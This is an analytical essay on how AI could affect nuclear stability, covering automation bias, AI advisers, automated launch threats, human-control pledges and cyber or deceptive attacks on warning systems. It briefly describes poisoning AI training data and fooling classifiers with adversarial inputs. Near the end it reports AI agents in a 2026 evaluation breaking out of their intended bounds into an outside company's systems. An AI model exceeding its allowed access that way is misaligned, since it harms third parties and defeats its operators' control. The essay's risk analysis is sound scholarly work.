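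To measure automation bias directly, Kahn and colleagues looked at easier rounds in which participants could check the AI's advice against a visual guide. The public followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of these rounds, and the cadets did so less often. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets had also identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the public, so they had more reason to trust their own judgement. The results also come from a 12-minute survey and may not apply to officers deciding whether a nuclear attack has begun.

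### An AI adviser

AI could influence a nuclear decision without being connected to the weapons. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 an AI system would play parts of military wargames better than any human. Commanders who had seen this would probably value its suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers. Everyday reliance on AI for directions and emails might add to their confidence, although those tasks have little in common with nuclear war. Workshop participants disagreed about whether they could imagine leaders letting a computer influence such decisions, and the split seemed to be generational.

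Because there has never been a nuclear exchange, developers would have to train and test an AI adviser on simulations, wargames and exercises instead of real data. Geist and Lohn point out that human advisers also lack experience of nuclear war. But leaders know this about their generals, whereas they might overestimate the expertise of a machine that has won thousands of simulated nuclear wars.

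A persuasive AI adviser, part of the 2040 expectation, is already possible. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, in seven simulated nuclear crises. The models could choose among 30 actions, from diplomatic concessions to destroying an enemy's cities, and they showed sophisticated reasoning.

It does not establish that the advice would be good. A game of Go has a winner, but nobody knows the correct way to handle most nuclear crises, so "superhuman" has no clear meaning there. The simulation's design also matters. Its escalation scale puts a nuclear threat at 350 and limited nuclear use at 450, the same distance as between a nuclear demonstration and a threat. A real leader might consider the step from threat to use much larger than the one before it.

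Geist and Lohn also discuss the "highly optimistic" idea of sharing the adviser's algorithm with the adversary. If each side could see what the other's system would recommend, neither would have to guess where the other's limits were. But an adversary could also go right up to those limits or look for ways to trick the system. Geist and Lohn reply that designers should assume an enemy will get hold of the algorithm anyway, so a system that works only if its algorithm stays secret is not good enough to use.

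That reply addresses security but not credibility. The adversary would still not know what intelligence the real system was receiving, whether the shared copy was the one in use, or whether the president would follow its advice. Governments may also be unwilling to share the code. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) think states are very unlikely to do so for an automated launch system, because they would fear that an enemy would find a weakness in it.

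### Fewer false alarms and more time

Both original studies expect some kinds of automation to reduce the danger. Better warning systems could produce fewer false alarms. Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think, and sturdier communications would make them less afraid of losing contact with their forces. Geist and Lohn add that better intelligence could make surprise attacks harder to prepare, which might allow smaller arsenals. That would require rivals to have similar capabilities and peaceful intentions. They also warn that a state confident in its ability to predict escalation might take more risks.

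Reducing false alarms would help, but most of the remaining alarms could still be false. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system never misses an attack and gives one false alarm every 27 years on average, and that the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year. About 97 per cent of its alarms would be false. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, operators would see one only about every 270 years, but nearly four in five alarms would still be false.

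Those operators would have good reason to trust the system and would be out of practice at doubting it. Kahn and colleagues cite an experimental finding that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Militaries would therefore need to keep independent checks even as the technology improved. The United States already requires two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm a missile attack. Depp and Scharre ask whether it should also require two AI systems with different algorithms and training data.

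### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz tries to reconcile the dangers and benefits by arguing that they arise in different periods. Automation bias is most likely during the early hype. After accidents and disappointments, people trust the technology less than they should, even though it is improving. With experience, their expectations eventually match what the technology can do.

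Distrust of automation can also do harm. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones, and this probably hurt their army's performance. In nuclear warning, distrust could lead a military to go without a system that would have caught a false alarm. But Horowitz thinks a little too much doubt might be useful when the question is whether missiles are on their way.

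RAND's workshop participants had similarly agreed that the riskiest time would come immediately after AI made something new possible. Moving from there to calibration is difficult. Armies could learn from battle how well a rifle worked, but nobody can observe how a nuclear warning system performs in a real attack, even if operators can see that it ignores harmless events. AI also changes quickly, so operators might have to start again with a new system before they had understood the old one. Horowitz presents the model as notional, and some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a cycle of hype and disappointment.

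### Automated threats

States may automate out of insecurity, but Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a state could also use automation to make its nuclear threats more believable. A threat against a country that can retaliate is often hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but that risk would not stop a computer programmed to launch.

*Out of the Loop Again* describes an experiment with more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that people would control the launch. Others read that Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. The paper explains that the scenario left out a threat of massive attack because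 respondents might have found it too hard to believe.

Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out its threat. The politicians were nine points more likely to support backing down, but on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain about what a machine would do. Sampling error could also explain the politicians' results. If about 50 politicians read each version and answered yes or no, the standard error of the difference would be nearly ten points.

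Respondents were also told that the automated system existed. A real government would have to convince its enemies that it had such a system, and it would have a reason to bluff. A state confident in its ability to retaliate could still automate in order to win a confrontation, a motive that the 2019 prediction leaves out. That state would have to publicise its system, whereas Perimeter could serve its purpose in secret.

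### Pledges of human control

In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, and both countries joined France in a statement on the same principle. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. About 60 countries have endorsed a broader declaration on military AI, which calls for training to reduce automation bias.

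CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon*, published in February 2025 by Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker, treats AI and nuclear weapons as part of a rivalry between the United States, China and Russia. Russia, which has Perimeter and is developing Poseidon, is not on Horowitz's list of states that have pledged to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. The US agreement with China was still informal in August 2026, when Schwartz and Horowitz called for a legally binding one that includes more nuclear powers.

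The promises also leave a lot of room for automation. Depp and Scharre ask whether the American policy would let an officer simply pass an algorithm's recommendation to the president or require someone to examine the underlying data first. The wording of an AI system's report could also affect an analyst's judgment. A system that detects a missile being fuelled could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch", and the second might lead the analyst to skip a question that the first would raise. Perimeter kept a human in the loop, the junior officer, but Depp and Scharre think current American policy would probably prohibit a similar system.

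Schwartz and Horowitz admit that a ban on automated launch would be extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify. They still think a formal commitment would increase the consequences for states that break the ban. But the countries least sure of their ability to retaliate have the most reason not to sign, so Schwartz and Horowitz also recommend that nuclear states make their own retaliatory forces more secure.

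## Cyberattack and deception against nuclear systems

A pledge to keep a human in charge of nuclear weapons offers little protection if an enemy can tamper with what that person sees. Geist and Lohn point out that, unlike AI used to plan a route or schedule a meeting, AI used in a nuclear confrontation faces an adversary who wants it to fail. That adversary has several ways to make it fail.

One risk is that a hacker could change the data that goes into an AI system, the conclusions that come out, or what appears on the screen after the system has reached the right conclusion.

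An enemy could also corrupt the data the system learns from. An insider might replace files, or someone might plant false examples in public data. An enemy could even do this without a cyberattack by setting false precedents, such as sending its missile launchers out on exercise every spring until a rival's AI learned to treat their departure as routine.

The remaining method is to manipulate the inputs of a system that has finished training. Researchers have made image-recognition software give whatever answer they wanted by changing pictures too slightly for people to notice. The attacker does not need access to the trained system, so restricting access is not enough to protect it. Misleading an AI that assesses nuclear threats may be harder than changing the pixels in a picture, because an enemy might have to move forces in a particular pattern or release statements in a particular order.

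Geist and Lohn expected these weaknesses to last a long time. Testing would help, but testers cannot think of every trick an enemy might try, a problem militaries also have with everything else they deploy.

### Fooling trackers and fooling warning systems

Subverting an enemy's AI is stabilizing when it lets a state hide its missiles from a tracking system, but it tempts a state to attack if that state thinks it can hide the attack from a warning system. Geist and Lohn imagine an attacker finding a pattern of launches and trajectories that the enemy's AI would classify as safe even as the missiles approached.

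Fooling a system that tracks hidden missiles should be easier than fooling one that warns of an attack. A state hiding its missiles needs only a few to survive. An attacker trying to conceal a launch would have to fool satellites, radars and the people watching them, and the enemy's submarines could still retaliate after the missiles landed.

However, a state that tells its rival about the deception gives the rival a chance to fix its tracking system. If the state keeps the deception secret, it becomes less afraid, but the rival may still believe it can destroy every launcher, and may attack as a result.

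RAND's third workshop suggested attacking the tracking system's sensors and communications instead. The attacker would not need to know how the AI works, and a software update would not undo the attack. But the enemy would probably notice, and if the same satellites also watched for missile launches, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

### Geist's "fog-of-war machines"

Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) examines deception at book length. Geist thinks AI may help the side that is hiding more than the side that is looking, and that total awareness is unreachable because there are limits to what anyone can work out under uncertainty. Many strategists, by contrast, expect AI to lift the fog of war by turning masses of sensor data into a clear picture.

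*Deterrence under Uncertainty* centres on the "fog-of-war machine", which Karadeniz (2025), in a review of the book, describes as a whole system of deception combining methods such as AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. Simon Ings, reviewing the book in *New Scientist*, writes that the resulting world favours neither side but helps "those who seek to confound".

A simple calculation, which is not Geist's, shows why fakery can be so effective. Suppose a country has 50 launchers and creates 450 false tracks in its enemy's data. If the enemy's software recognises 90 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 10 per cent of the fakes for launchers, it would list 90 targets, half of them real. If better fakes fooled it 60 per cent of the time, it would list 315 targets, only one in seven of them real. At three warheads per target, the attacker would need 945 warheads instead of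 270, and would still miss five launchers.

The result depends on how cheaply each side can improve. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* uses the Cold War idea of a cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of an extra weapon with the price of neutralising it. The same comparison applies to fakes, and the side that is hiding wins if a convincing fake costs far less to make than to expose. A country with much better AI than its rival might reverse that ratio, so Geist's argument is most convincing when the two sides have roughly equal AI.

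Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear that a great power developing superintelligent AI could gain an opportunity for a disarming strike. In the book's last chapter, Geist expresses "tempered" optimism. The caution is warranted because techniques that hide missiles could also be used to confuse a warning system or imitate a commander.

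### Secret attacks on command and control

In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues gave only one sentence to the idea that AI might improve deliberate cyberattacks on nuclear command and control, and they doubted that this would be feasible soon. Two political scientists had already explained why such an attack could start a war even if it worked perfectly.

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) describes an alleged American Cold War programme called Canopy Wing. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents about it, supposedly from a NATO source. The plans included using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. Temporarily blinding the Soviet Union would have achieved little by itself, since the Soviets would have repaired their systems and prepared for an attack. Gartzke and Lindsay infer that the Americans could have used these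 methods only once, together with a strike on the Soviet weapons.

Their argument about escalation runs as follows:

1. Nuclear states can afford to show off their weapons, because an enemy that knows about them still cannot stop them all. Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square and let satellites observe their bases. This openness helps both sides agree on how bad a war would be.
2. Hackers have to keep their methods secret. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.
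3. A state that secretly disables part of a rival's nuclear command system therefore cannot mention its advantage without losing it.
4. The rival goes on relying on a deterrent that may no longer work.
5. In a crisis, both sides think they can stand firm, and each expects the other to back down.

In an example with invented numbers, two states are arguing over something worth 100 points. After a successful intrusion, the attacker expects to gain 75 points from a war, so it rejects any settlement worth less. The victim thinks a war would ruin the attacker and offers it only 10. The victim would offer more if it knew the intrusion had succeeded, but the attacker cannot prove that without helping the victim repair the damage.

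The outcome changes if the victim detects something, or thinks it has:

| What the victim detects | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| A problem it cannot fix | The other side can bluff, or the victim may fire before it loses its weapons | The attacker can demand concessions, or the victim may fire before it loses its weapons |
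| A problem it fixes | Suspicion makes the conflict worse | Suspicion makes the conflict worse |

Gartzke and Lindsay think the most dangerous pairs are a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state is likely to get into the weak one's networks unnoticed. They are less worried about the United States and Russia, which are both good at defending their networks.

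This argument is theoretical and secrecy makes it hard to test, but wargames offer some support. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) found that the greater danger came from overconfidence in cyber exploits (ways to use a flaw to break into a system), which encouraged players to attack nuclear forces more aggressively. Vulnerability was a secondary danger, because it encouraged players to automate or to give lower-level commanders authority to launch. Gartzke and Lindsay themselves think cyberattacks add only slightly to a "miniscule" risk of nuclear war, but that even a slight increase matters when the consequences are so large.

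### When a conventional attack hits a nuclear system

An attacker can also cause nuclear escalation without meaning to affect nuclear weapons. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) discusses nuclear security expert James Acton's work on the entanglement of conventional and nuclear systems. Many satellites, command centres and communication links serve both kinds of force. In a war between the United States and China or Russia, each side would have good reasons to attack the other's links in order to weaken its conventional operations. As the damage mounted, the victim would lose some of its ability to detect a nuclear attack or give orders to its nuclear forces. It might then think that the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike.

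Acton emphasises that Chinese or Russian attacks on American systems could also cause escalation, a possibility that scholars had largely ignored since the Cold War.

Hacking is easy to misread because spying and sabotage begin in much the same way. A government that finds an intruder in its warning network may not be able to tell whether the intruder wants to read the data or switch the network off. Better detection would reduce the danger Gartzke and Lindsay describe, in which the victim is unaware of the intrusion, but would create more of these ambiguous discoveries.

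Schneider argues that the risk depends on how a country builds its networks. If a few large hubs control only nuclear forces, an enemy can be fairly sure what it would gain by attacking them, so deliberate escalation becomes more likely. If the hubs also serve conventional forces, the main danger is that an enemy will attack them during a conventional war and escalate inadvertently. A network of many small, connected parts is harder to disable, but its complexity makes accidents more likely when it serves both conventional and nuclear forces. Using such a network only for nuclear forces would be safest, but expensive and inefficient.

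Modern warning networks have so many sensors that losing one matters little, and AI can help fill the gap or discard an odd reading. But the sensors send their data to a few processing centres. An enemy that cut a centre's electricity might gain only a short time, because the centre should have a backup generator. Schneider is more concerned about an enemy that leaves the centre running and changes its data. Operators who do not understand the algorithms might then distrust everything they see, including accurate warnings.

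Schneider thinks such manipulation could make the chance of accidental nuclear use "extraordinarily high", which seems too strong. Operators who distrust their screens might hesitate to launch, and Schneider notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspect a cyber problem. The danger would be greater if a government had already put its forces on alert and authorized junior commanders to launch them, since fewer people would have less time to catch a mistake.

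### The case for hacking nuclear forces

The strongest reason to hack an enemy's nuclear forces is to limit the damage if war comes. If a country with ten missiles is about to fire them, disabling five could save several cities. A country with hundreds would still have more than enough left to retaliate. The benefit is therefore greatest against a small arsenal such as North Korea's. Gartzke and Lindsay think the American confrontation with North Korea is also where a secret intrusion is most likely to lead to war.

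Hacking might also help a state get its way without fighting. During a crisis, the state could reveal that it had broken into its rival's command system. The rival would realise that its position was weaker than it had thought and might compromise. This would work best if the malware was somewhere hard to reach, such as inside hardware, so the rival could not remove it in time. But the rival could go back on the agreement once it had fixed its system, or it could fire the weapons that still worked.

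A vaguer fear of hacking could also encourage restraint, because a government that suspects its command system is vulnerable may avoid crises. Schneider reviews studies of past cyber operations, conventional wars, wargames and surveys, and finds that cyber operations are not generally associated with more violent crises and sometimes calm them. They may provoke less anger than bombs, and their effects are often temporary. But most of this evidence concerns targets that matter much less to a government than its nuclear deterrent.

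### Tools that stray and third parties

Horowitz and colleagues gave more attention to cyber operations that were not meant to affect nuclear forces. An autonomous cyber tool, which chooses some of its own actions after its operators release it, could spread from an ordinary military network into a strategic one. The country that found it there could not easily tell that it had arrived by accident.

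This concern seems more realistic now than it did in 2019. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into an outside company's systems. The incident didn't involve nuclear weapons, but it shows that capable agents can get past barriers their operators expected to contain them.

An intrusion could also start catalytic escalation, the third-party danger in the 2019 paper. Gartzke and Lindsay expect that a government that finds an intruder during a nuclear crisis could easily identify the culprit, because there would be few suspects. A third party could exploit that assumption. If India found malware in its warning system during a confrontation with Pakistan, it would probably suspect Pakistan before it considered a terrorist group.

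Few third parties have had the skill to do this. Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, studies Chinese state-sponsored hacking and other AI-enabled attacks and argues that the gap in skill between governments and everyone else is shrinking. Breaking into a nuclear network would still be much harder than attacking a company, but a third party might not need to. Attacking a satellite link that both conventional and nuclear forces use could be provocative enough.

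### What AI hackers change

AI systems can now do much of the technical work of a skilled hacker. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the Claude Mythos model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 autonomously found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and combined several flaws into more sophisticated attacks. Axios reports in *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that US Cyber Command is also working on offensive and defensive uses of AI, and has dedicated funding for AI for the first time in 2026.

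These advances weaken the 2019 paper's doubts about feasibility but do not remove them, because an attacker who finds a flaw still needs access to the system. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War*, Lindsay writes that the difficulty of getting remote access to nuclear command systems and secretly controlling them "cannot be overstated". Schneider explains that an attacker may have to tap a cable inside the enemy's territory or get within range of an encrypted radio link. To sabotage many weapons at once, an attacker might have to tamper with their components years before they entered service. AI can help plan such operations, but someone still needs physical access to the cable or the factory.

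Defenders can use the same technology, as Horowitz and colleagues expected. A military could have AI find and repair flaws in its own code before an enemy found them. That would also make secret exploits less dependable, since an attacker could never be sure that a flaw was still there. This might deter a cautious attacker, but the wargame results suggest that some leaders would trust their exploits too much.

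Governments may also become more afraid of hacking than the evidence justifies. A state that finds no intruder in its command system cannot prove there is none, and it now has to allow for attackers that can search for flaws far faster than people can. That fear could lead to the risky automation that Horowitz expects from insecure states. Even if nobody had hacked it, a government that no longer trusted its links to its missiles might give more authority to local commanders or to machines.
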